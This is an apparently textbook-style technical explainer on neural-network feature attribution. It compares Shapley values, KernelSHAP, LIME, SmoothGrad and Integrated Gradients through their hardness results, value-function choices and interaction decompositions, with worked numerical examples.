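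Each order of adding features is a path along the edges of the box, and the Shapley value averages over all such paths, so it belongs to the same family of path averages as Integrated Gradients. Because it uses only the network's scores at the corners, rescaling a feature, even nonlinearly (for instance by taking logarithms), leaves its Shapley value unchanged as long as the network is adjusted to give the same scores. The drawback is that the Shapley value ignores everything the network does between the corners.

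### KernelSHAP

With d features there are 2^d sets to evaluate, which is about a million for 20 features and 10^30 for 100. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, whose SHAP framework (for Shapley additive explanations) popularised Shapley values in machine learning in 2017, proposed an approximation called KernelSHAP. It treats the attributions as the coefficients of a linear model that predicts v(S) from which features are present. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, trace the underlying result to work by Charnes and others in 1988. The Shapley values are the numbers φ_1, …, φ_d that minimise

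Σ_S k(S) · [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{j in S} φ_j]²,

where k(S) = (d − 1)/[C(d, |S|)·|S|·(d − |S|)].

The weight is infinite for the full set, so the fit must satisfy completeness exactly. For the example unit, both one-feature sets have weight 1/2. The fit therefore minimises ½·(1 − φ_1)² + ½·(0 − φ_2)² subject to φ_1 + φ_2 = 2. Substituting φ_2 = 2 − φ_1 and setting the derivative to zero gives φ_1 = 3/2 and φ_2 = 1/2, as before.

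The weights are largest for sets that contain almost no features or almost all of them. With ten features, a set of one has weight 0.1 and a set of five has weight of about 0.0014. KernelSHAP samples sets in proportion to these weights and fits the linear model to the sample. The fit would be exact if it used all 2^d sets, but sampling introduces random error, and a single run does not show how large that error is. LIME, another method, also fits a weighted linear model to altered inputs, but the user chooses the weights.

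### How hard exact computation is

The formula has exponentially many terms, but that alone does not make exact computation slow. For a linear model, the difference for a given feature is the same in every term. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that computing all the Shapley values is as hard as computing the function's average score, up to a polynomial factor. Their result assumes that the features are statistically independent and that v(S) averages the score over random values of the absent features.

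The Shapley values give the average score because, by completeness, it equals f(x) minus their sum. To compute the Shapley values from average scores, Van den Broeck and colleagues calculate the average score under several slightly different probability distributions. Each average is a known linear combination of the sums of v(S) over sets of each size, so solving a system of linear equations gives those sums, and from them the Shapley values.

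The average is easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and random forests. For logistic regression it is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. It is also #P-hard for networks with sigmoid units, because each such unit is a logistic regression. For logistic regression, the difficulty arises only when explaining the probability, because the score before the final sigmoid is a weighted sum, whose Shapley values are trivial to compute. In a network with hidden sigmoid units, explaining the score before the final step is still hard.

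Replacing the average with a single fixed baseline does not make Shapley values tractable to compute in general. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) show this in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* with sigmoid networks that imitate weighted votes. Deciding whether a given voter can ever change the outcome is known to be hard, and computing the Shapley value of the corresponding feature would settle it.

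Even one ReLU is enough. Yamazaki and Matsui (2025), in *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games*, study value functions of the form

v(S) = max(0, Σ_{i in S} w_i − w_0),

with positive weights and a threshold w_0 between zero and their sum. This is a ReLU unit with every feature at 1 and every baseline at 0, and the example unit has weights 2 and 1 and threshold 1. They prove hardness using the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers a_1, …, a_m splits into two groups with equal sums. Give the unit weights 2a_1, …, 2a_m and one extra feature of weight 1, and set the threshold to a_1 + … + a_m + 1. Now pair each order of adding the features with its reverse. The extra feature normally contributes 0 in one of the two orders and 1 in the other, which averages to 1/2. But if the features before it have exactly half of the others' total weight, it only brings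 the sum up to the threshold and contributes 0 in both orders. Its Shapley value is therefore below 1/2 exactly when the list can be split equally.

By the same pairing argument, each feature's Shapley value is w_i/2 when the threshold is half the total weight. Integrated Gradients gives the same values. If the example unit's threshold were 1.5 instead of 1, both methods would give (1, 1/2).

These results concern the worst case and exact answers. For a single ReLU of this form, Yamazaki and Matsui give an efficient sampling method with guaranteed accuracy, and an exact method that is fast when the weights are small integers. For whole networks, *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes upper and lower bounds on v over large groups of sets at once. It starts with all the sets in one group, splits the group by whether a particular feature is present, and keeps splitting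 where the bounds are too far apart. If the network is affine over a whole group, as it is when the group's inputs all lie in one linear region of a ReLU network, the bounds on each feature's effect meet and the group needs no further splitting.

On tables of data, the method of Boetius and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for up to 25 features, taking about five minutes for the largest case. Plain enumeration was faster for up to 20 features but ran out of memory beyond that. For a dataset with 60 features, the method took 13 seconds to narrow every Shapley value to within 10% of the network's output, though it failed to reach this precision on three datasets with fewer features. On a small digit classifier, Boetius and colleagues divided an image into 64 patches and obtained exact values in 34 seconds, even though there are 2^64 sets of patches. They attribute this speed to the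 score being constant over many of the sets. Networks with smooth activation functions took longer. On one dataset, exact values took 25 seconds with ReLU, 70 with Swish and 670 with tanh.

The exact values can also be used to check the approximations. On the three datasets that Boetius and colleagues present, a newer estimator called LeverageSHAP had smaller errors than KernelSHAP for the same networks, while another, TreeMSR, did well on some datasets and poorly on others.

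### What "absent" means

All these calculations depend on the choice of v, and there are three common ones. A fixed reference sets the absent features to one baseline. The interventional value function keeps the features in S at their input values and averages the score over values of the absent features drawn from the data, without regard to the values in S:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The conditional value function averages only over cases that agree with the input on S:

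v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The interventional and conditional versions are the same if the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues use a two-feature example to show how they differ when the features are correlated. Both features are 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, and they are always equal. The network computes f(x1, x2) = x1, so it does not read x2 at all. At the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the fixed reference, the results are:

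| Value function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Interventional | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | (1/2, 0) |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |

The first two versions give x2 no credit. The conditional version splits the credit equally between x1 and x2, because x2 = 1 implies that x1 = 1 and therefore that the score is 1. This doesn't violate Shapley's dummy axiom, which requires zero credit only for features that never change v. Although f doesn't depend on x2, adding x2 to the empty set changes the conditional v.

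### The causal argument for the interventional version

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is right for explaining a model. They distinguish a property of an object from the number that someone enters into the model. The properties may cause one another in complicated ways, but only the numbers entered cause the output. Setting one input does not change the others, although observing its value changes what one should expect of them. If someone sets the inputs in S to particular values, the other inputs therefore keep their usual distribution, and the average output is the interventional v(S). Calculating it requires no knowledge of causal relations in the world.

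They also tested both versions on linear models, where they took the correct attribution of feature j to be w_j·(x_j − E[X_j]). The interventional values were more accurate on both simulated data and smartphone measurements of human activity. But the interventional version gives exactly this formula for a linear model, so the tests show how much the two versions can differ but are not independent evidence for either.

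One objection to the interventional version is that it seems to violate symmetry, because it can give different attributions to two features that have the same value and that the function treats alike. Suppose the score is x1 + x2, where the features are independent and each is 1 or 2. If x1 equals 2 with probability p and x2 equals 2 with probability q, the attributions at the input (2, 2) are 1 − p and 1 − q, which differ unless p = q. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is sensible, because a value further from its average accounts for more of the score's difference from its average. The conditional version gives the same attributions here, so the objection is not a reason to prefer it.

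Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it by treating the features as independent, which in effect computes the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues therefore consider the software right but its original justification wrong. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used SHAP software use the interventional version by default.

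### Unnatural inputs and the case for the conditional version

The interventional version combines some features of the input with values from other inputs, and the result may be unlike anything in the data. In the two-feature example, it evaluates the network at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Occlusion and fixed references have the same problem. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. If removing a pixel means painting it black, the Shapley values for a photograph of a dog will partly reflect that tendency.

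The example unit shows how much can depend on such inputs. Suppose again that the features are always equal, and compare the unit with its mirror image, which has the weights exchanged. Both functions give 0 at (0, 0) and 2 at (1, 1), so no observation can distinguish them. They differ only at the two points that never occur. At (1, 1), the attributions are:

| Function | Interventional | Conditional |
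|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1) | (3/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 − 1) | (1/4, 3/4) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The interventional version correctly reflects that the functions respond differently to x1 and x2. But training gave no reason to prefer one function to the other, so the ranking would mislead a user who takes it as a fact about the data.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that a model can match the true relationship perfectly on all realistic inputs and still have very different Shapley values from it. The paper also describes how Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that relied entirely on sensitive features such as race for realistic inputs, but behaved differently on the unnatural inputs that the explanation method generates. The resulting Shapley values gave the sensitive features no credit.

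This can happen without anyone intending it. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) reports a test on synthetic data for which the correct explanation was known. The outlier-detection model was right every time. But replacing features independently made its outputs very different from those on actual data, and the explanations were wrong. Replacing features with values consistent with the rest of the input avoided this.

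Calculating the conditional version of v(S) directly from a dataset requires rows that match the input on every feature in S. If the features are continuous and the input is itself a row, usually no other row shares even one value with it. Then v(S) equals f(x) for every nonempty S, so the first feature added gets all the credit, and averaging over orderings gives every feature the same attribution whatever the network computes. Users must therefore fit a model of how the features depend on each other, and errors in that model affect the attributions.

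The conditional version can also be much harder to compute. Marzouk and colleagues show that for linear regression and decision trees, the interventional version takes polynomial time under a broad class of distributions in which features may be dependent, while the conditional version is NP-hard. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that the conditional version is hard even for a function that returns one feature, when the other features depend on it through a simple naive Bayes model. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) shows that asymmetric Shapley values, which use only orders with causes before effects, can be computed efficiently in the naive Bayes setting for models such as decision trees. But these values don't satisfy the symmetry axiom, and they require a causal graph.

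*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right version depends on whether the attributions should describe the model or the data. In the example with f = x1, the interventional version gives x2 no credit, which is the right answer for someone who wants to know which features the network uses. Someone who wants to know which measurements are informative about the prediction needs the conditional version, since x2 is as informative as x1. Interventional values correctly describe the network's response even when the inputs are unnatural, but those inputs may be irrelevant to how people use the network.

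### Rankings that change with retraining

The example unit and its mirror image illustrate a theorem by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, about ranking features by importance when some of them are strongly correlated, or collinear. The importance of a feature is here a single nonnegative number for a whole model, such as the average absolute Shapley value over a dataset. The theorem concerns three properties of a ranking:

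- It is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger importance in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of attributions adding up to a score difference.

Caraker and colleagues assume that for any two features in a correlated group, there is one model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is. They call this the Rashomon property, a name that refers to the observation that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so a ranking that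 is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models. They also verified the proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption, and Caraker and colleagues give conditions under which it holds. Suppose that exchanging two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and that exchanging those two inputs in any model in the class gives another model in the class. The exchanged model then has the same expected error and ranks the two features in the opposite order. The example unit and its mirror image are such a pair. Their average importances over the two possible inputs, measured by interventional Shapley values, are (3/4, 1/4) for one and (1/4, 3/4) for the other. Correlation alone is a weaker condition than this symmetry. If one of two correlated features has a much larger effect on the outcome, every good model may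 rank it first.

The conditional values avoid the conflict in this example only because the two features are always equal, which makes their values tied. According to Caraker and colleagues, the impossibility also applies to conditional Shapley values when correlated features have equal causal effects.

Their result for neural networks assumes that training makes one feature in each correlated group dominant and that the random starting weights determine which one. They also make and test more precise predictions for gradient-boosted decision trees. Across 77 public datasets, retraining these models with different random seeds produced unstable rankings in 68% of cases. Two interchangeable features should swap order in half of all pairs of models, and the observed rate on a breast cancer dataset was 48%.

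Their remedy is to train several models and average the importances, which gives (1/2, 1/2) for the example unit and its mirror image. They report that averaging over at least 25 models lowers the rate of flips below 1%. Interchangeable features come out tied, so the ranking is no longer complete. The average also describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so it can be the wrong quantity for explaining one deployed network. The example unit, for instance, does respond more strongly to x1. The theorem is consistent with this and implies only that another training run need not reproduce the same order.

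## Linear approximation around an input: where gradients and perturbations agree

KernelSHAP obtains Shapley values by fitting a linear model to the network's scores with different sets of features removed. LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced a year earlier, makes the same kind of fit but gives the most weight to inputs close to the original. Although such a fit uses only the network's outputs, it converges to an average of gradients for one natural choice of nearby inputs.

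### LIME

LIME removes random sets of features, such as words from a text, and records the score v(S) with only the features in S present. It then finds the intercept b and the coefficients φ_1, …, φ_d that minimise

Σ_S π(S) · [v(S) − b − Σ_{j in S} φ_j]²,

where the weight π(S) falls exponentially as the altered input moves away from the original. The coefficients are the attributions. LIME often selects a few features first and fits only those, which keeps the explanation short.

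For the example unit, suppose that each removed feature multiplies the weight by a factor w between 0 and 1. The four corners of the unit square then have weights 1, w, w and w², and setting the derivatives of the weighted error to zero gives

φ_1 = 2 − w/(1 + w) and φ_2 = 1 − w/(1 + w).

As w approaches 0, only the corners with at most one feature removed affect the fit, and the attributions approach the occlusion values (2, 1). With w = 1, all four corners count equally, and the attributions are (3/2, 1/2), the same as the Shapley values. With more than two features, equal weights generally don't give the Shapley values. With w = 1/2, the attributions are (5/3, 2/3), which sum to 7/3, more than the score's increase of 2 from the baseline. Completeness can fail in this way because LIME, unlike KernelSHAP, does not force the fit to match the scores at the input and the baseline.

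The choice of weights therefore changes the attributions even when the fit uses every possible set. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, people without expertise in machine learning used LIME to pick which of two classifiers would work better in the real world. This is evidence that the explanations are useful, but it does not favour one choice of weights over another.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

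SmoothGrad_i(x) = E[∂f/∂x_i(x + ξ)],

where the entries of ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), σ is usually 10–20% of the range between an image's smallest and largest pixel values. The original paper, *SmoothGrad* (2017), also applies the same averaging to Integrated Gradients, and finds that training a network on noisy images makes its gradient maps clearer even without averaging.

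Averaging the network's scores over noisy copies of the input, instead of averaging the gradients, gives a blurred version of the network's function, f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ξ)]. Moving x by a small step moves every noisy copy by the same step, so the average of the gradients at those copies, which is SmoothGrad, is the exact gradient of f_σ.

The same gradient can be computed without differentiating the network. Write a = x + ξ for a noisy copy and p for the density of the noise. Then

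f_σ(x) = ∫ f(a) · p(a − x) da,

where x appears only in the density. For Gaussian noise, the derivative of p(a − x) with respect to x_i is p(a − x)·(a_i − x_i)/σ², which gives

∂f_σ/∂x_i = E[f(a) · (a_i − x_i)]/σ².

This is a form of Stein's identity. It expresses SmoothGrad as a weighted average of the model's outputs on noisy copies of the input, with positive weights where the noise raises feature i and negative weights where the noise lowers it.

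At (1, 1) with σ = 1, the weighted sum entering the example unit is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation √5, so it is positive with probability 0.814. The gradient is (2, 1) when the unit is on and (0, 0) when it is off, so SmoothGrad gives 0.814·(2, 1), or about (1.63, 0.81). As σ shrinks, the result approaches the gradient, (2, 1), and as σ grows, it approaches (1, 1/2), because the unit is then on about half the time. At the baseline (0, 0), where the gradient is zero, SmoothGrad with σ = 1 still gives (0.65, 0.33). All these numbers are slopes, so they need not add up to a difference in scores.

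Some of the noisy copies may not be valid inputs. If a pixel is black, half of its noisy values are below the smallest possible brightness. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats the effect of such samples as a separate source of noise in the map, and reports its proportion as high as 12.6% in one experiment. Averaging more samples does not remove this, because the effect is part of the average.

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups SmoothGrad with NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of its input. SmoothGrad depends only on the function the network computes, but NoiseGrad can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, because they can respond differently to changes in their weights.

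### The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues

The formula with outputs is also the solution to a linear regression. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, define a continuous version of LIME, C-LIME, which samples noisy copies a from the same Gaussian as SmoothGrad and chooses b and w to minimise

E[(f(a) − b − w·(a − x))²].

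At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each w_i is zero. The entries of a − x have mean 0, variance σ² and no correlation with each other, so the condition reduces to

σ²·w_i = E[f(a)·(a_i − x_i)].

Dividing by σ² gives Stein's formula, so w_i is the SmoothGrad value. Agarwal and colleagues prove the result for any Gaussian centred on x with an invertible covariance matrix Σ. In this general case, both methods converge to Σ⁻¹ times the vector of covariances between the features and the score.

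The theorem requires continuous features, the same Gaussian for both methods, and a linear model without distance weights or a penalty on its coefficients. Standard LIME, which removes features or sorts their values into bins, does not meet these conditions. If the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, adding a penalty of λ times the sum of squared coefficients multiplies all the attributions by σ²/(σ² + λ) and leaves their ranking unchanged.

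The function must also meet a stronger condition than the paper states. Agarwal and colleagues require only that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. A step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 meets this requirement. Its derivative is 0 everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad gives 0. For the input x = 0, C-LIME fits a line to outputs of 0 on one side and 1 on the other, and the line's slope is about 0.40/σ. The two methods therefore disagree on decision trees, whose outputs change only in jumps. They agree on ReLU networks, which are continuous and have bounded slopes.

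With finitely many samples, the two methods give different estimates. The number of gradients SmoothGrad needs to keep the error below ε grows at most in proportion to (G/ε)²·ln d, where G is the largest possible length of the gradient. The corresponding bound for C-LIME grows in proportion to d·ln d, partly because a linear fit needs at least d + 1 scores to determine its coefficients, whereas a single gradient contains all d slopes. An image with 150,528 pixel values would require at least 150,529 evaluations, so LIME usually treats patches of an image as its features.

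In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, the two methods nearly coincided with about 100 samples, far fewer than the bounds suggest. These experiments used small networks and three datasets with at most 15 features, so they provide little evidence about images. According to the C-LIME bound, very small noise should require more samples, but both methods converged faster in the experiments when the noise was smaller. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that their worst-case analysis explains this mismatch.

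### How much smoothing stabilises the gradient

A gradient can jump when the input x crosses the boundary of a linear region, but SmoothGrad changes gradually because a small shift in x moves few of its noisy copies across the boundary. Agarwal and colleagues state that moving the input by a distance s changes the SmoothGrad attributions by at most G·s/(2σ), regardless of the number of features.

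This constant is too small. The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has G = 1, and its SmoothGrad value near x = 0 changes at a rate of √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ, which exceeds the stated maximum of 0.5/σ. The proof loses a factor of 2 when it converts the difference between two probability densities into a total variation distance. Stein's identity, applied to the gradient instead of the score, gives the correct bound of √(2/π)·G·s/σ. Doubling the noise still halves the bound, but the SmoothGrad value then describes a wider neighbourhood.

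### Attributions as linear fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend the connection to eight methods. In their framework, an explanation is the simple model g that minimises the average of some loss between f and g over a chosen neighbourhood of the input. For all eight methods, g is linear, and only the neighbourhood and the loss differ. With a baseline of zero, the choices are:

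| Method | Inputs in the neighbourhood | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise around x, shrinking to zero | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise around x | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise around x | Scores |
| Gradient × input | Points near x on the line from zero to x | Slopes with respect to scaling factors |
| Integrated Gradients | All points on the line from zero to x | Slopes with respect to scaling factors |
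| Occlusion | x with one feature removed | Drops in the score |
| LIME | x with sets of features removed, weighted by distance | Scores |
| KernelSHAP | x with sets of features removed, with Shapley weights | Scores |

Integrated Gradients attributions are the best-fitting slopes of a linear model in factors t_i, where each t_i multiplies one feature x_i. By the chain rule, the derivative of the score with respect to t_i is x_i·∂f/∂x_i, whereas the linear model has a constant slope w_i. The w_i with the smallest average squared distance from this derivative is the derivative's mean, so the best w_i is the average of x_i·∂f/∂x_i as all the factors rise together from 0 to 1.

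The same argument would make any average of gradients a best linear fit, so the framework adds little to the original definitions of these methods. The fit for occlusion is even less restrictive, because each coefficient only has to match one drop in the score, which it does exactly. The framework is more useful for showing how the choice of loss affects the attributions. With Gaussian noise, matching slopes and matching scores give the same answer. On the line from zero to x, matching slopes gives Integrated Gradients, but matching scores would determine only the sum of the attributions, because all features change in the same proportion.

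When the network itself is linear, the methods that add noise to the input recover its weights w_i, whereas the other five give w_i·x_i. Han and colleagues argue that a good explanation should recover the network's own function, and they recommend the first group for continuous data. But using this test assumes that the user wants to know the sensitivity to a feature, w_i, rather than the feature's contribution, w_i·x_i. A stronger argument against removing features is that it can miss how the score changes between the baseline and the input. For example, the score sin(πx) is 0 at both the input x = 1 and the baseline x = 0, so occlusion assigns zero to the feature, although the slope at x = 1 is −π.

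### The no-free-lunch theorem

A linear model that fits a network well in one neighbourhood may fit badly in another. Han and colleagues express this as a theorem. Let 𝒢 be the class of simple models, and let

d(f, 𝒢) = min over g in 𝒢 of the largest loss of g at any input.

The quantity d(f, 𝒢) is the worst-case loss of the best simple model. By the theorem, however well an explanation g* fits f in one neighbourhood of x, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, 𝒢).

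To prove this, let x_adv be the input where g* has its largest loss, and let the second neighbourhood consist of the points on the line from x to x_adv. This neighbourhood contains x_adv, so the largest loss of g* in it equals its largest loss anywhere. That loss is at least d(f, 𝒢), because g* is in 𝒢 and, by definition, no model in 𝒢 has a worst-case loss below d(f, 𝒢).

For the example unit on the unit square, with absolute error as the loss, the best affine function is (4/3)·x1 + (2/3)·x2 − 1/3. Its largest error is 1/3, so d(f, 𝒢) = 1/3. The local affine map at (1, 1), 2·x1 + x2 − 1, has no error near (1, 1) but is wrong by 1 at (0, 0).

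The second neighbourhood can extend as far as needed to include a point where the explanation approximates f poorly, so the theorem does not imply that explanations fail close to the input. In effect, it shows that a linear function cannot match a nonlinear one everywhere. If f is linear, d(f, 𝒢) is zero and the theorem does not imply any approximation error.

The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of attribution methods. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a network that estimates life expectancy, then altered the features that each method ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, this should barely change the prediction. When they set those features to zero, the methods based on removal or scaling did best, but when they added Gaussian noise, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. Such a test therefore favours methods that use the same alterations as the test.

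### Attributions as weighted sums of outputs

Stein's identity writes SmoothGrad as a weighted average of outputs, and occlusion and Shapley values are already weighted sums of outputs. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that this form follows from two properties. One is linearity. The other is continuity in the function's values: if a sequence of functions approaches f uniformly over all inputs, their attributions must approach those of f. For continuous functions on inputs between 0 and 1, every attribution with both properties has the form

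φ_i(x, f) = ∫ f(y) dμ_{i,x}(y),

where μ_{i,x} is a unique signed measure, which assigns positive or negative weights to regions of the input space. This is the Riesz–Markov theorem from functional analysis, applied to each feature separately.

For occlusion, the measure has weight +1 at the input x, weight −1 at x[i → x′_i], and no weight elsewhere. The integral is then f(x) − f(x[i → x′_i]). For the Shapley value of x1 in the example unit, the weights are +1/2 at (1, 0) and (1, 1) and −1/2 at (0, 0) and (0, 1).

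In both cases the weights sum to zero, so adding a constant to f does not change the attributions. The theorem does not require the weights to sum to zero. Partial dependence, one of the methods that Taimeskhanov and Garreau recover, holds feature i at its value and averages the score over the other features. With uniform averages, it gives the example unit attributions of (3/2, 1) at (1, 1), and adding 5 to the function would add 5 to both. Taimeskhanov and Garreau accept such methods because they consider completeness and the dummy axiom too restrictive.

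The integral simplifies for ReLU networks because they are affine on each linear region, and the average of an affine function over a region equals its value at the region's centre of mass. If all the weights are positive, the attribution is therefore the sum, over linear regions, of each region's total weight times the score at its weighted centre. This formula is exact, but a large network has too many regions for anyone to evaluate it directly.

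As Armenta's result about networks with similar outputs implies, gradients are not continuous in the function's values, so they do not have this integral form. An example is

f(x1, x2) = ε·sin((x1 − x2)/ε²).

The score stays within ε of 0, but on the diagonal x1 = x2 the gradient is (1/ε, −1/ε), which grows without bound as ε shrinks.

Integrated Gradients has the same problem. The straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) stays on the diagonal, so the attributions are also 1/ε and −1/ε. They satisfy completeness because they cancel. With ε = 0.01, adding this function to the example unit changes no output by more than 0.01, but it changes the Integrated Gradients attributions from (1.33, 0.67) to (101.33, −99.33). The same addition changes an occlusion or Shapley attribution by at most 0.02, and a SmoothGrad attribution with σ = 1 by less than 0.01.

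The example depends on the path running exactly along the ripples. A path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.9) crosses many ripples, and their slopes largely cancel, so neither attribution changes by more than 0.1. Trained networks may rarely contain such a pattern, but we cannot rule it out from their outputs alone.

*GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) represents Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and LIME as integrals of each feature's marginal contributions instead of the scores. For Integrated Gradients, these contributions involve derivatives, so the result does not guarantee that networks with similar outputs have similar attributions.

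### Gradient × change plus a remainder

Despite these differences, complete methods have a common part. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider any attribution that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, which they call sensitivity. Take a function with continuous second derivatives and write it as its tangent at x plus whatever is left:

f(z) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·(z − x) + R(z).

By linearity, the attribution of f is the sum of the attributions of these parts. The constants receive nothing, and for the linear part the axioms leave only one possible answer, as in the linear model. Therefore

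φ_i(x, f) = ∂f/∂x_i(x)·(x_i − x′_i) + φ_i(x, R).

The first term, gradient × (x − baseline), is the same for every such method. The equation alone does not make the methods similar, because the remainder could be large. To limit it, Taimeskhanov and Garreau assume that the attribution is Lipschitz in the function: if two functions differ by at most δ at every input, their attributions differ by at most L·δ. With all features between 0 and 1, |R| is at most ½·M·d, where M is the largest curvature of f in any direction. The remainder's attribution then has length at most

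L·d·M/2.

Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy the assumption. Each value is an average of differences between two scores, so it changes by at most 2δ, which gives L = 2√d. The sine example shows that Integrated Gradients does not satisfy the assumption. Occlusion and SmoothGrad satisfy it, but they are not complete, so the decomposition does not apply to them.

The conclusion still holds for Integrated Gradients, but by a different argument. At a fraction t of the way from the baseline x′ to x, the gradient differs from ∇f(x) by at most M·(1 − t)·‖x − x′‖. Averaging this difference over the path and multiplying by the changes in the features limits the remainder to ½·M·‖x − x′‖². The sine function satisfies this bound because its curvature is of order 1/ε³.

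How similar the attributions are in practice depends on the size of these bounds. For Shapley values on an image with 150,528 features, the bound L·d·M/2 is about 58 million times M, so it is informative only if the function is almost exactly linear. For a ReLU network, M does not exist at the kinks. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest approximating such a network with smooth functions, but the curvature of these functions, such as softplus, grows without limit as the approximation improves.

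For the example unit, the remainder is the −1 that gradient × input leaves over. Shapley values divide it equally between the features, while Integrated Gradients divides it in the ratio 2:1. If a function is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom gives each feature the full change in its own term, however curved that term is. Two such methods can therefore disagree only about the part of a function in which features act jointly.

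## Interactions: how methods divide a joint effect

The score x1·x2 at input (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), is purely a joint effect, because it is 1 when both features have their input values and 0 when either is at its baseline. Gradient × input gives (1, 1), because both partial derivatives equal 1. Occlusion also gives (1, 1), because removing either feature removes the whole score. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give (1/2, 1/2). In this example, the methods differ only in whether their attributions add up to the score or to twice the score.

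The methods differ more for x1²·x2 at the same point. Gradient × input now gives (2, 1) and Integrated Gradients gives (2/3, 1/3), while occlusion and Shapley values give the same answers as before. Shapley values use only the corners of the unit square, where x1² equals x1, so squaring x1 doesn't change them. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the line (t, t), which are 2t² for x1 and t² for x2, to get 2/3 and 1/3. If we write the function as x1·x1·x2, Integrated Gradients gives a third to each factor, so x1 gets two thirds. Shapley values divide the product equally between the features, however often each one occurs.

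### Two decompositions

To compare such rules for any function, we need to separate its joint effects from its individual ones. For a smooth function, the Taylor expansion around the baseline x′ does this. It writes f(x) as f(x′) plus a sum of terms of the form

I(κ) = c(κ)·(x_1 − x′_1)^κ_1 · … · (x_d − x′_d)^κ_d,

where the exponents κ_i are whole numbers and c(κ) is the corresponding derivative of f at the baseline divided by κ_1!·…·κ_d!. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, group the terms by the features they contain. The terms with x_i alone add up to its independent effect. The terms that contain exactly the features in a set S add up to the interaction of S, which vanishes as soon as any feature in S returns to its baseline.

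The Möbius transform needs only a value function v, not derivatives. It gives each set S the number

m(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T),

which game theorists call a Harsanyi dividend. For two features, the joint dividend is v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). The dividends of all subsets of S, including the empty set, add up to v(S), so m(S) is the part of v(S) that no smaller set accounts for. The example unit has m({1}) = 1, m({2}) = 0 and m({1, 2}) = 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1.

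Deng and colleagues prove that the two decompositions agree when the Taylor series represents the function and v sets absent features to the baseline. Setting features to the baseline removes exactly the Taylor terms that contain them, so the remaining Taylor groups add up to v(S), as the dividends do. Only one set of numbers can do this for every S.

ReLU networks have dividends but no useful Taylor series. At (0, 0) the example unit is off and all its derivatives are zero, so its series gives a score of 0 everywhere. Deng and colleagues suggest studying a network with softplus units instead, but this works only when the softplus bends gently. If softplus replaces the ReLU in the example unit, the series around (0, 0) converges at (1, 1) only when the sharpness β is below about 1.11, which makes the unit much smoother than a ReLU.

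The dividends also give simple formulas for the removal methods. A feature's occlusion score is the sum of the dividends of all sets that contain it, because removing the feature eliminates them. Its Shapley value is the same sum with each m(S) divided by |S|. For the example unit, occlusion gives x1 a score of 1 + 1 = 2 and x2 a score of 0 + 1 = 1, and the Shapley values are 1 + 1/2 and 0 + 1/2. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), the dividends are 1, 1 and −1, and the interaction is negative because the features are redundant. Occlusion counts the −1 in full for both features, so each scores zero.

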